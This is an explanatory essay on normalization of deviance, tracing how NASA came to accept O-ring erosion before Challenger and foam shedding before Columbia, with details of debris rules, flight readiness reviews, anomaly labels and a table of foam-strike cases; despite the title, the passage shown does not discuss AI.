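# Normalization of deviance: the Columbia foam strikes and the question of recurring AI misbehavior

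## What was the foam, and how did NASA decide that a Shuttle was safe to fly?

"Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal and acceptable. She drew the idea from the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. On 16 January, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch from Florida, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The crew flew a sixteen-day science mission without knowing that it had opened a hole in the wing's heat shield. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air went in through the hole and melted the aluminum structure behind it. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had been coming off Shuttle tanks for almost 22 years, against NASA's own design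 rules. The official accident report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), uses Vaughan's phrase for that history and defines it as "the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen."

### The vehicle and its foam

The Orbiter was the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew and returned to Earth. Columbia, Challenger, Discovery, Atlantis and Endeavour were all Orbiters. An Orbiter's three main engines drew their propellant from the External Tank, a cylinder 153.8 feet long. The tank was the largest piece of the Shuttle, and the Orbiter and the two Solid Rocket Boosters were fastened to it. On Columbia's last flight, the boosters separated after two minutes and seven seconds and fell into the Atlantic, where crews recovered them for reuse. The main engines shut down about eight and a half minutes into the flight, and the tank separated.

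NASA never recovered an external tank after launch, so engineers had to judge how its foam had behaved from photographs and from damage to the Orbiter. After night launches, they often had no photographs.

NASA numbered Shuttle missions in the order it planned them, with the prefix STS for Space Transportation System, but often launched them in a different order. Columbia's last flight, STS-107, was the program's 113th. The two flights just before it were STS-112 and STS-113.

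NASA centers and contractors in several states shared responsibility for the hardware. Johnson Space Center in Houston ran the Shuttle Program. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the External Tank, which Lockheed Martin built in New Orleans. Another contractor, United Space Alliance, did most of the day-to-day work of operating the Shuttles.

The tank needed insulation because it held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. Without it, the warm Florida air would have boiled the propellants, and water vapor and nitrogen from the air would have condensed and built up thick ice on the tank. The ice could have broken off at launch and damaged the Orbiter, so NASA put foam on the tank partly to protect the Orbiter from debris.

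Machines sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam, which looked much like the spray insulation that hardware stores sell. Workers sprayed some fittings by hand because they were too awkward for a machine. These included the two titanium fittings where a pair of struts called the bipod attached the Orbiter's nose to the tank. Workers sprayed foam over each fitting in thin layers, let it dry and shaved it into a wedge about two feet long and one foot wide. These wedges were called the bipod ramps, and foam from the left one hit Columbia.

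After the accident, investigators cut open three bipod ramps and found voids, bits of debris and other flaws beneath the surface, often along the boundary between sprayed layers. Inspectors could not have found such flaws before a launch because they checked the ramps by eye, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Board), NASA had no qualified technique for examining the foam without cutting into it.

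The foam hit the Orbiter's Thermal Protection System, the heat shield for re-entry. On Columbia, some 30,000 tiles covered the larger areas, and parts of this covering were so soft that a thumbnail pressed lightly into it left a mark. The nose cap and the front edges of the wings got hotter than the rest, above 2,300 degrees, so NASA protected them with Reinforced Carbon-Carbon (RCC), a hard, brittle laminate of carbonized fabric with a silicon carbide skin. Each wing had 22 RCC panels along its front edge, and the aluminum structure behind them had to stay below 350 degrees.

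The two materials failed differently. Tile damage was common, and Orbiters had survived a great deal of it. NASA replaced more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981. NASA had no such experience with RCC, because nothing had gone all the way through a panel in flight before 2003. According to a NASA analysis, an Orbiter could survive a hole of up to one inch in most panels, but only up to a quarter of an inch in the lower surfaces of panels 8 through 10. The foam hit Columbia near the lower half of panel 8.

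### What the specifications required

NASA's specifications for the Shuttle included two rules about debris. The first required engineers to design the whole system "to preclude the shedding of ice and/or other debris from the Shuttle elements" wherever such debris would endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission, or would "adversely impact turnaround operations," the work of getting a landed Orbiter ready to fly again. Foam that only made extra tile repairs for technicians therefore still violated the first rule.

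The second rule applied only to the tank: "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank" on the pad or during ascent. The only exception was insulation that wore away normally as the air heated it. Pieces still came off, ranging from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase.

A third requirement set how hard a knock the heat shield had to take. The figure was 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight after it has fallen a little over an inch. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *NASA's Space Shuttle Columbia*, a synopsis of the Board's findings, puts the foam that hit the wing at 1.7 pounds, and the Board put its speed relative to the Orbiter at between 625 and 840 feet per second. That works out to something between 10,000 and 19,000 foot-pounds, more than a million times the design figure. (The foam came in at a shallow angle,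 so the panel took only part of this. It hardly matters at such a ratio.)

Such a low figure could be justified only because of the other two rules. The specification explicitly did not require the wing's front edge to withstand debris or ice, on the ground that these would pose no threat during launch. The designers left the heat shield weak because they assumed that the tank would shed nothing. Any shedding therefore violated the tank's own requirement and removed the reason for accepting a fragile wing.

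The assumption failed on the first flight. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. The Board found that no Shuttle mission it examined had met the debris impact requirements, but someone had still approved each launch.

### How a launch got its approval

NASA approved launches through a series of reviews, each of which ended in written certification. Managers of the separate projects (the Orbiter, the tank, the boosters) held their reviews first, followed by the Shuttle Program. The last and most senior was the Flight Readiness Review, which the head of NASA's Office of Space Flight chaired about two weeks before launch. There NASA and its contractors certified that the required analyses and checks were complete and that they indicated "a high probability for mission success."

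Senior managers then signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness. By signing, they also agreed to accept any remaining identifiable risk, for reasons set out in the review. NASA called these reasons flight rationale.

The certificate could carry an exception for unfinished work. Exceptions went to the Mission Management Team, a group of managers who convened about two days before launch and stayed on duty until landing. STS-107 had one exception, for tests on a tie-rod part in which NASA had found a crack. Shortly after midnight on launch day, the team learned of a new problem. Recent tests had shown that the material in a ring joining the boosters to the tank was weaker than the minimum, so in the worst case the ring might not meet the required safety factor of 1.4 (the ability to carry 1.4 times the greatest expected load). The managers considered an analysis of that flight's conditions,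 waived the requirement and launched ten and a half hours later.

This was ordinary procedure. Flying with a departure from a requirement was not in itself against NASA's rules. But in the case of the ring, somebody had identified the departure, stated the requirement and given an engineering reason, specific to that flight, for setting it aside.

NASA had a separate process for problems that turned up during a flight. After each landing, technicians counted the pits and gouges in the heat shield, and a team of image analysts, the Intercenter Photo Working Group, studied the launch film. Their findings could go to the Program Requirements Control Board, a standing body of Shuttle managers chaired by the Shuttle Program Manager and unrelated to the investigating Board. The control board could declare an event an In-Flight Anomaly and assign it to one of the projects.

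Before the next launch, the responsible organization had to resolve any anomaly with that status or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or the crew. It presented its case at the next Flight Readiness Review, and if the managers there accepted it, they "closed" the anomaly. An anomaly that nobody could close could delay the next flight. *Columbia's Last Mission*, a case study NASA wrote to train its own managers, notes that such a delay could in turn push back assembly of the International Space Station.

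The weak point in this process was how anomalies were closed, because managers had no fixed standard for what counted as resolving a problem or as proof that it was resolved. After the first known loss of foam from a bipod ramp, in 1983, the Orbiter Project reported that it had repaired the tiles, and the review closed the anomaly on that basis. The certification papers did not mention correcting the cause. The Board concluded that the closing process "is not well-documented and appears to vary."

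The Program Requirements Control Board could also take the milder step of assigning a project an "action," which required the project to look into the problem and report back by a certain date. An open action did not stop the next launch, and Program rules did not require the Flight Readiness Review to discuss it.

### Four labels

When managers closed anomalies or judged new ones, they used a few official terms, two of which came from NASA's requirements for reporting problems. An "in-family" problem was a reportable one that NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood." Performance outside the permitted limits could also count as in-family if it had happened before, with specific approval from the Shuttle Program or the design project. "Out-of-family" meant performance outside the expected range, or something new.

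When United Space Alliance classed a problem as out-of-family during a flight, its engineers had to bring in their NASA counterparts. The combined group was then supposed to become a "Tiger Team," with a checklist and defined responsibilities. An in-family problem did not trigger these steps.

Both terms sort problems by familiarity. This is useful, since engineers can usually say more about the tenth case than about the first, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a problem is. The words "analyzed" and "understood" in the definition of in-family were meant to address that. If engineers apply them loosely, any fault that recurs often enough will qualify as in-family.

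The other two labels did concern danger. NASA called something an "accepted risk" when four things held: the threat was known and understood, nobody could eliminate it completely, the circumstances behind it were unlikely to recur, and it was therefore tolerable. "Not a safety-of-flight issue" also began with a threat that was known and understood, but one that "does not pose a threat to the crew and/or vehicle." (The wording is NASA's. A threat that poses no threat is an odd thing, and may have helped to blur the two.)

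The labels "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue" are nearly opposite on paper. A manager who called foam an accepted risk was conceding that it could hurt the Orbiter and taking responsibility for flying anyway, while one who called it not a safety-of-flight issue was denying that it could. The difference matters when a larger piece comes off. Managers who had accepted a risk would have an obvious reason to ask whether this was still the risk they had agreed to, whereas managers who had denied the danger would have no agreed risk to compare it with and would see only a repair issue.

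NASA's offices did not consistently distinguish accepted risks from problems that posed no safety issue. After a foam loss on STS-50 in 1992, the Integration Office at Johnson closed its anomaly as an accepted risk, while the tank's managers at Marshall closed theirs because they judged that the same foam was not a flight or safety issue. The disagreement remained ten years later, when NASA had to settle on one wording at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 and chose "accepted risk."

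Read strictly, neither label fit. Both required NASA to understand the threat, but the Board found that the agency did not fully understand why foam came off. Accepted risk also required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur, but foam came off on most missions. NASA's system did little to reveal such mismatches. The agency analyzed hazards when it designed a part and again when it changed or replaced one, but the Board noted that it had no process for updating the analysis when an anomaly occurred.

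## What does normalization of deviance mean, and how does it work?

Vaughan took up the Challenger accident in 1986 because it looked like misconduct. She had already written about corporate crime and wanted another case in which people inside an organization broke rules to reach its goals. According to the first official findings, NASA had flown for years with a known fault in the seals of its booster rockets, and its managers, under pressure to keep to the launch schedule, appeared to have broken safety rules. Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that in the thirteenth month of her work she checked the three most controversial violations against NASA's own procedures and found that none of them was actually a violation. She dropped her hypothesis and started again. Her resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged in 2015), argues that the people who launched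 Challenger made a mistake while following the rules.

### What counts as deviance

Vaughan gave her plainest definition in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article on what wildfire crews could learn from Challenger. She explained that NASA's engineers and managers at first saw certain evidence as a signal of potential danger, because it showed that a design was not performing as predicted. After considering the evidence, they reinterpreted it in an official decision as "acceptable and non-deviant." So people have to notice a departure before they can normalize it.

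A part deviates when it does something its design did not allow for. To an outsider, an organization deviates when it knowingly keeps using such a part. Vaughan wanted to know how people inside NASA came to see nothing deviant in doing so. In Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*, she told an interviewer that behavior that looks objectively deviant from outside can become normal to insiders. Insiders compare the latest flight with the last few flights, while outsiders compare it with the original specification.

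NASA's launch constraints show how far apart these readings were. In 1985, after serious damage to the booster seals, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it before every remaining flight. Members of the presidential commission that investigated the accident were angry because they took "waived" to mean "ignored." Vaughan found that at NASA, a launch constraint required engineers to give a problem an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded an exception after that review.

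The commission also found the words "acceptable risk" on the engineering charts for the boosters, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member, likened the practice to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the Shuttle. She traced them to a 1981 NASA document that required engineers to decide before each flight whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable, so the words meant that someone had made this assessment.

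This clears the managers of breaking rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were good. According to the commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986), Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint himself, so one manager could impose a constraint and then waive it six times in a row.

Later writers often use the phrase more loosely, for any rule-breaking that has become a habit. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for instance, uses it to describe how departures from safety protocols become ingrained. That definition fits a hospital ward where staff skip a checklist until nobody remembers using it, but NASA's staff filled in their checklists. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US health agency, comes closer to Vaughan's meaning when it likens the idea to status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. The comparison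 retains the idea that people reinterpret warnings, but treats this as something that happens in individual minds rather than in an organization's official decisions. Vaughan's narrower sense is worth keeping because an audit can catch people who skip steps, but an audit of the booster project's paperwork would have found most of the steps in order.

### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases full of solid propellant. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between the cases had to hold in the burning gas, the second as a backup to the first. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, designed and built the boosters for Marshall. The commission, formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. Any scorching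 therefore departed from the original standard.

Engineers had reason to doubt the joint before the Shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which reduced the squeeze on the rings. The engineers called this joint rotation and did not think it would cause significant problems.

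Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos for his superior to sign, and in the January 1979 memo he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable." NASA responded by fitting larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint. A NASA committee judged the booster's certification satisfactory in September 1980, and the first Shuttle flew in April 1981.

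Investigators read Ray's memos as a warning that managers had ignored. Vaughan found that Ray later joined the team that made the changes he had listed, and that before the night of the launch he agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan reconstructed every decision about the joint from 1977 to 1985 and found the same five steps repeated in launch after launch. First, engineers examined the recovered boosters and found damage that they took as a signal of potential danger. Second, the problem was officially acknowledged. Third, engineers reviewed the evidence, looked for the cause, and calculated how much damage the ring could withstand. Fourth, managers and engineers officially accepted the risk based on that review. Fifth, the Shuttle flew.

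The launch is part of the cycle because a safe return turned the review's numerical limit on tolerable damage into a precedent. The next time engineers found damage, they could compare it with that limit instead of with the expectation of no damage.

The pattern began with the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary O-ring (the first of the pair) by 0.053 inches. Thiokol suspected holes in the putty that shielded the rings from heat, tested better ways of laying it, and later helped bring in a different putty. But the Commission found that nobody reported the erosion to the top-level Flight Readiness Review for the next flight, and that Marshall did not give it a number in its tracking system.

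Vaughan regards this as the critical decision, because the engineers had expected no damage, found some, and accepted it. One manager told her that "you can't go back" after accepting the first anomaly.

By 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that joint rotation left the second O-ring unable to seal once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. On 17 December that year, they changed the joint's official rating from Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundancy, to Criticality 1, the rating for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. On paper, this removed the main reason for tolerating damage to the first ring.

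In practice, engineers still relied on the second ring, but on more limited grounds. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who later opposed the Challenger launch, testified that bench tests had shown the second ring holding its contact for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. He gave this as his basis for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had." By then, engineers accepted a backup that worked for about a sixth of a second, and they defined normal by what had already happened.

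After a launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had passed a primary ring and reached the backup ring. They judged that the primary ring's erosion was within their experience and that the backup was undamaged, and they accepted the result. After a later flight, 51-B, they found erosion on a backup ring in one of the booster's nozzle joints. That finding led to the launch constraint of July 1985 and Mulloy's six waivers. In less than four years, NASA had gone from expecting that gas would not touch the rubber rings to flying after a backup ring had eroded.

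The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' record of past damage to "an elastic waistband," which stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. (Vaughan wrote that chapter of the Board's report, so it is not independent support for her theory.) The Board also says that NASA later moved the joint back to Criticality 1R and, in the month before Challenger's launch, closed the problem out of its reporting system. The Commission disagrees about the rating, and lists the joint as Criticality 1 from December 1982 onward.

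Engineers routinely revise their expectations after a test, and each of these decisions looked reasonable to the people who made it. They reviewed each flight's damage separately and saw the trend across flights only afterwards. They also learned a good deal about how much the rings eroded but much less about why.

### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan's *System Effects* (2005) explains why engineers did not see the O-ring damage as the plain warning it now appears to be. The Shuttle had an unprecedented design and needed repairs after every flight, so problems were normal and did not in themselves alarm anyone. The order in which the O-ring evidence arrived also made it harder to interpret, in three ways.

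A signal was mixed when undamaged flights followed a damaged one. Engineers would find damage, trace it to a specific cause and correct it. For example, a piece of lint on a ring was enough to cause erosion, and lint is easy to remove. After several flights came back undamaged, the engineers concluded that they had understood and fixed the problem.

A signal was weak when it was hard to interpret or when its cause seemed unlikely to return. The launch of January 1985 followed three nights of 19 to 20 degrees on the pad, which is rare in Florida. Some engineers suspected that cold had contributed to the damage, but they had no temperature data, and there were several other possible causes. They also thought such cold was unlikely to recur, so there was, in Boisjoly's words, "no scramble to get temperature data," which they needed a year later.

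Vaughan calls the damage on the January 1985 flight the worst up to that point, while the Commission says the November 1981 flight had the worst. They seem to be measuring different things. The 1981 flight had the deepest erosion of a primary ring in a joint between cases, and a Marshall manager testified that the 1985 flight had the worst case of gas blowing past a primary ring.

A signal became routine when it came so often that people expected it. From the middle of 1985, erosion appeared on every flight. By then NASA had adopted a procedure to seat the O-rings properly, and engineers knew that it made erosion more likely. They preferred well-seated rings with some erosion to badly seated rings without it. When erosion appeared as they had predicted, they became more confident that they understood the joint. But they had predicted only how much rubber would burn, and getting that right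 was little evidence that the joint was safe.

These categories are broad enough that almost any series of warnings would fit one of them. The explanation therefore depends on documents showing how engineers interpreted each case when it came up.

### The culture of production

The signals explain how engineers could misread the joint once or twice. Vaughan points to pressures on the whole agency to explain why they kept doing so for years. During the Apollo Moon program, Congress had given NASA more or less what it asked for. Support then shrank, and NASA won approval for the Shuttle by presenting it as a kind of bus that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites on frequent flights. NASA's funding therefore came to depend on keeping to the flight schedule. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the Shuttle "operational," meaning that the test period was over.

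Vaughan calls the result a culture of production, in which people treated compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. NASA's older technical culture survived within it, so engineers still had to support every recommendation with rigorous numbers. This requirement worked against the crew. Engineers whose figures showed that the joint could tolerate the erosion had no grounds for halting flights to find out why it eroded, and reviews would not accept a worry without numbers to support it.

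A third demand, for strict procedure, added reassurance. People who had followed every rule believed that they had done everything possible for safety.

Engineers felt the pressure too. They are trained to work within budgets, deadlines and chains of command, and a NASA manager told Vaughan that managers and engineers thought alike because they were all engineers. Nobody had to order anyone to value the schedule. A manager on the booster project told her that he had spent far more of each day on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, while on the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings."

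NASA did stop flying for other faults. When engineers found a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, they grounded the Shuttle until they had a permanent fix, because everybody could see how a cracked duct might destroy it. NASA delayed flights for obvious dangers, but not for an ambiguous one that the Shuttle seemed to withstand.

### Structural secrecy

NASA also had people in the Flight Readiness Review and its safety offices whose job was to catch such a slide. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy. The way an organization divides its work and passes on information can hide how serious a problem is from the people who oversee it, even when nobody is trying to conceal anything.

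At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers defended thick packages of charts in arguments that lasted all day. By the top level, the same material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguities and contradictory data were gone. Senior officials relied on the project groups for their engineering, so each review built on the conclusion of the one below. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it visited only at intervals and learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

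The Commission's account focused more on individual managers, who did not pass bad news up. Neither the official in charge of space flight nor the manager of the Shuttle program knew of the launch constraint or its six waivers. The certification papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick, but none mentioned the O-ring problem. Mulloy, however, testified that everyone had known.

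Vaughan also holds that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and its history. This is compatible with the Commission's finding, since an official could know that the rings erode without knowing that a formal constraint exists. But summarizing alone can hardly explain why several inches of paper leave out the erosion. Either someone chose to omit it, or people on the project no longer considered it news. The Commission's evidence favors the second explanation, since it concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the risk was critical.

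### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26 degrees for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah thought this was far outside anything they had tested or flown, and that evening they joined a 34-person teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. It was the first time NASA had made a launch decision by teleconference, and the first time engineers had recommended against a flight on the eve of launch.

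The engineers had little time to prepare. Ground crews would start filling the External Tank at half past midnight, and draining it was slow and expensive, so the engineers set a deadline that would allow a decision before then. They divided up the charts and faxed each one as they finished it, without looking over the whole set.

The last chart recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the figure for the January 1985 launch, which had damaged the rings. Other charts weakened that recommendation. One set of data suggested that the rings would hold at 30 degrees, and another showed damage on the warmest launch, at 75. The engineers had taken some of the charts from earlier presentations in which they had recommended flying.

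Marshall's managers attacked the argument. A limit of 53 degrees would have applied to every later flight, and Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's people then left the line to confer. The engineers had no new data, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. When the group came back on the line, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody in Utah spoke.

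The engineers in Utah did not know that people at Marshall and Kennedy had expected a cancellation. The senior decision maker at Marshall had already begun a list of people to call to stop the launch. People at Marshall and Kennedy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The conference ended at 11:15 p.m. The next morning Challenger lifted off at 36 degrees, and the O-rings in a booster joint failed to seal. The Shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died.

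In Vaughan's view, the participants that night did what NASA had trained them to do. They challenged the engineering, insisted on numbers, and left decisions to those with the authority to make them. These habits were useful for testing claims that a launch was safe, but that night they put the burden of proof on engineers who argued that a launch might be unsafe. She thinks a hunch from experienced engineers should have been enough to stop a launch, even though it could never justify one. NASA discussed and accepted the cold as it had earlier anomalies, this time in a single evening.

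### A gamble or a mistake

The Commission's account of the years before the accident broadly matches Vaughan's, in that both say NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. The dispute is over what people knew. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The press simplified this into a story in which managers heard that the launch was dangerous and took the risk to stay on schedule. Vaughan calls the managers in that story amorally calculating, and argues that they did not exist.

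Her best evidence dates from before the accident. The engineers who protested on the night of 27 January had themselves assessed the joint in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying in official reviews, so if the managers were gambling, the engineers had contributed to it.

She also found that the hearings gave a lopsided picture of the teleconference. Fifteen working engineers had taken part, but the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. The Commission had three months for the whole investigation, and its members searched the large archive by name and keyword, so they read documents without seeing what came before and after them. Vaughan spent most of a decade reading the record in order.

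Another of her arguments is weaker. Every launch had a second opportunity in the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees, and she reasons that managers who believed the morning unsafe would simply have waited. But the afternoon would still have been below the engineers' 53-degree limit, so waiting would not have met their objection. At most, her argument shows that the managers were not knowingly risking lives to save a few hours. Rule-following doesn't settle the matter either, because people can gamble without breaking rules.

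In Vaughan's account, the schedule affected everyone, including engineers, mostly by determining which problems got time and money in the years when NASA could have fixed the joint. Replacing the managers could prevent another accident if their recklessness caused this one, but if Vaughan is right, careful replacements working under the same budget, reviews and definitions of risk could gradually come to accept a flaw in a different part.

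## How did foam strikes come to be treated as a maintenance matter?

Before the first Shuttle flew, NASA's managers expected launch, orbit and re-entry to wear the heat shield, so they budgeted for new tiles and for the time technicians would need to fit them. NASA could then treat foam damage to the tiles as part of this maintenance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls this "a small and logical next step," which NASA took based on experience, without a thorough analysis of the hazard.

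Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Challenger commission and the Board, told reporters in April 2003 that in the early days engineers feared for the main engines on the way up and for the tiles on the way down. She added that the damage nearly always turned out to be something that only took time to repair between flights, and that people "got used to repairing that" (Harwood, 2003, *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding*).

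The table lists the main cases, as the Board reconstructed them. "Marks" are pits and gouges in the Orbiter's tiles.

| Flight | Damage or loss | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-1, April 1981 | More than 300 tiles beyond use | Replaced the tiles |
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 inch piece of the left bipod ramp gone | Closed after repairs to the Orbiter |
| STS-27R, December 1988 | 707 marks and one tile gone, from booster material | Closed after a change of booster coating |
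| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes in the tank's foam, the largest reaching into the left ramp; 111 marks | Closed with a theory of trapped gas; added vent holes |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten bare patches on a tank flange | Closed as "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Two holes in the foam, 8 to 12 inches wide; 159 marks | Still open when the next flight launched |
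| STS-45, March 1992 | Two gouges in an RCC panel on the right wing | Closed as unexplained, "most likely orbital debris" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 inch piece of the left ramp gone; largest tile gouge of the program | Closed twice, under two different labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 × 4 inch corner of the left ramp gone; 290 marks | Nobody noticed the ramp loss |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Foam loss, with damage over a large area of tile | Closed as "in-family" |
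| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 × 3 inch piece of the left ramp gone | Nobody noticed the ramp loss |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 marks, 109 of them over an inch | Called "out-of-family"; closed ten flights later at an "acceptable level" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 inch piece of the left ramp gone; gouge in a booster's insulation | No In-Flight Anomaly; an action, still open when Columbia launched |

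### Repairs and vent holes

On STS-7 the fault was in the tank, but NASA repaired the Orbiter. By 1986 managers were openly discussing how much of this damage to accept. Arnold Aldrich, then the Shuttle Program's manager, told the Challenger commission about four or five tanks that had shed large patches of foam from high up, where the pieces "had a good shot at the Orbiter underbelly." NASA had photographed one tank after separation to confirm the source. It then discussed with Rockwell, which built the Orbiters, what damage would be acceptable given the repairs technicians could make, and Rockwell argued for caution. Aldrich told the story to show how well the program managed risk, and much of it supports him. But he was describing an effort to decide how much debris to tolerate, when the specification allowed none.

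The closest call before Columbia involved a material other than foam. About 85 seconds into STS-27R, the second flight after Challenger, debris struck the underside of Atlantis, likely from the heat-resistant coating on the nose cap of the right booster. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander, Hoot Gibson, later said that Atlantis "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." One tile was missing, which exposed the Orbiter's skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna, and Gibson told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

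After STS-27R, NASA dealt with the source of the debris by switching the nose cap to an improved coating before it closed the anomaly. The engineers who reviewed the damage noted that the program's attention to tile damage rose and fell with the severity of the latest case, and that better records would make trends easier to follow. They also recommended looking for design changes to eliminate debris sources in general. According to the Board, NASA did not improve the monitoring. NASA closed the anomaly as a fault in one coating, although the flight had shown that debris could strip a tile and leave the Orbiter's survival to luck.

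After STS-32R, the tank's managers tried to treat a cause of the foam loss. They told the next Flight Readiness Review that pockets may have formed where the ramp's foam met the tank's metal skin. On this theory, gas trapped in the pockets built up pressure until it popped the foam off, so engineers poked small holes in the nearby foam to let the gas out. Tests after the Columbia accident ruled out the mechanisms NASA had considered a prime source of foam loss and pointed to others.

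In 1990, the External Tank Project closed the anomaly from STS-35 on the grounds that damage to the Orbiter had not increased and that the foam was not a safety-of-flight concern. Around the same time, NASA first called foam loss a "turnaround" issue. (The Board traces the phrase to the review for STS-36, which flew before STS-35, so either the phrase is older than this case or the mission number is a mistake.) NASA's own debris rules forbade shedding that disrupted turnaround, so the label implied that the foam loss broke those rules, though the people using it seem not to have noticed.

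### Three cases in 1992

Early in 1992 NASA launched STS-45 while the foam anomaly from STS-42 was still open, which the Board identifies as the first such launch. The tank's managers had neither resolved the problem nor shown it to be harmless. The foam loss was later described as an unexplained or isolated event, and Marshall told later reviews that it did not affect safety of flight.

STS-45 then came back with two gouges in RCC panel 10 of the right wing, the larger nearly two inches long, deep enough to expose the material under the panel's coating. NASA's safety office was still raising the matter two days before the next launch, but managers cleared the flight. Laboratory tests later found bits of stainless steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel but did not reveal where they came from. Nothing links these gouges to foam, but they showed that something could hit the front edge of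 a wing hard enough to damage it. The explanation given for them, "most likely orbital debris," was a guess that required no changes to the Shuttle.

The third case was STS-50, whose ramp loss left a gouge in the tiles nine inches long, four and a half wide and half an inch deep. NASA's two offices gave it the incompatible labels described earlier, accepted risk at Johnson and no safety issue at Marshall. In Integration Hazard Report 37, the Integration Office at Johnson judged the damage shallow and attributed the foam loss to "inadequate venting," which suggests that the 1990 vent holes had not been enough. The office closed its anomaly two days before the next launch. Ten years later, managers were still relying on Hazard Report 37 when they decided whether to fly after STS-112.

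### In-family, then out-of-family

When foam came off on STS-56 and STS-58 in 1993, managers closed both anomalies with notes that the debris was "in-family," or within the experience base. Foam losses now qualified for this milder label because earlier flights had lost foam too. The Board cites the two flights as evidence of an increasingly casual approach.

Columbia landed from STS-87 in December 1997 with so many marks that engineers compared it with 71 similar flights and declared the damage out-of-family. That label led them to look for a cause. Small pieces of foam, about the size of popcorn, had come off the panels where the boosters joined the tank. Foam had always come off there, but this time it had started earlier in the ascent. Engineers traced the change to the gas that made the foam expand. NASA had replaced the old gas, a chlorofluorocarbon, to use fewer such chemicals, and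 the new one created pressures and stresses inside the foam.

Over the next nine flights, the tank's engineers thinned the foam on the panels and added vent holes, but foam kept coming off and the anomaly stayed open. After the tenth flight, STS-101, the Program Requirements Control Board ruled that shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level" and closed the anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that these measures only brought the damage back to its usual level. Because NASA had defined out-of-family damage by comparison with earlier flights, engineers could stop once the damage resembled what those flights had suffered. The work also left the bipod ramps unchanged, since workers still sprayed those by hand with foam made with the old gas.

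At the hearings in April 2003, Board member Scott Hubbard told the tank's engineers that they had brought an impressive list of fixes from 22 years, but that the damage was "pretty much a flat line." The Board's image of an elastic waistband suits the O-rings better than the foam, because the average foam damage hardly changed and the ramp pieces lost in June 1983 and June 1992 were longer than the one lost in 2002. NASA's response weakened, but unevenly, since its longest effort came after STS-87.

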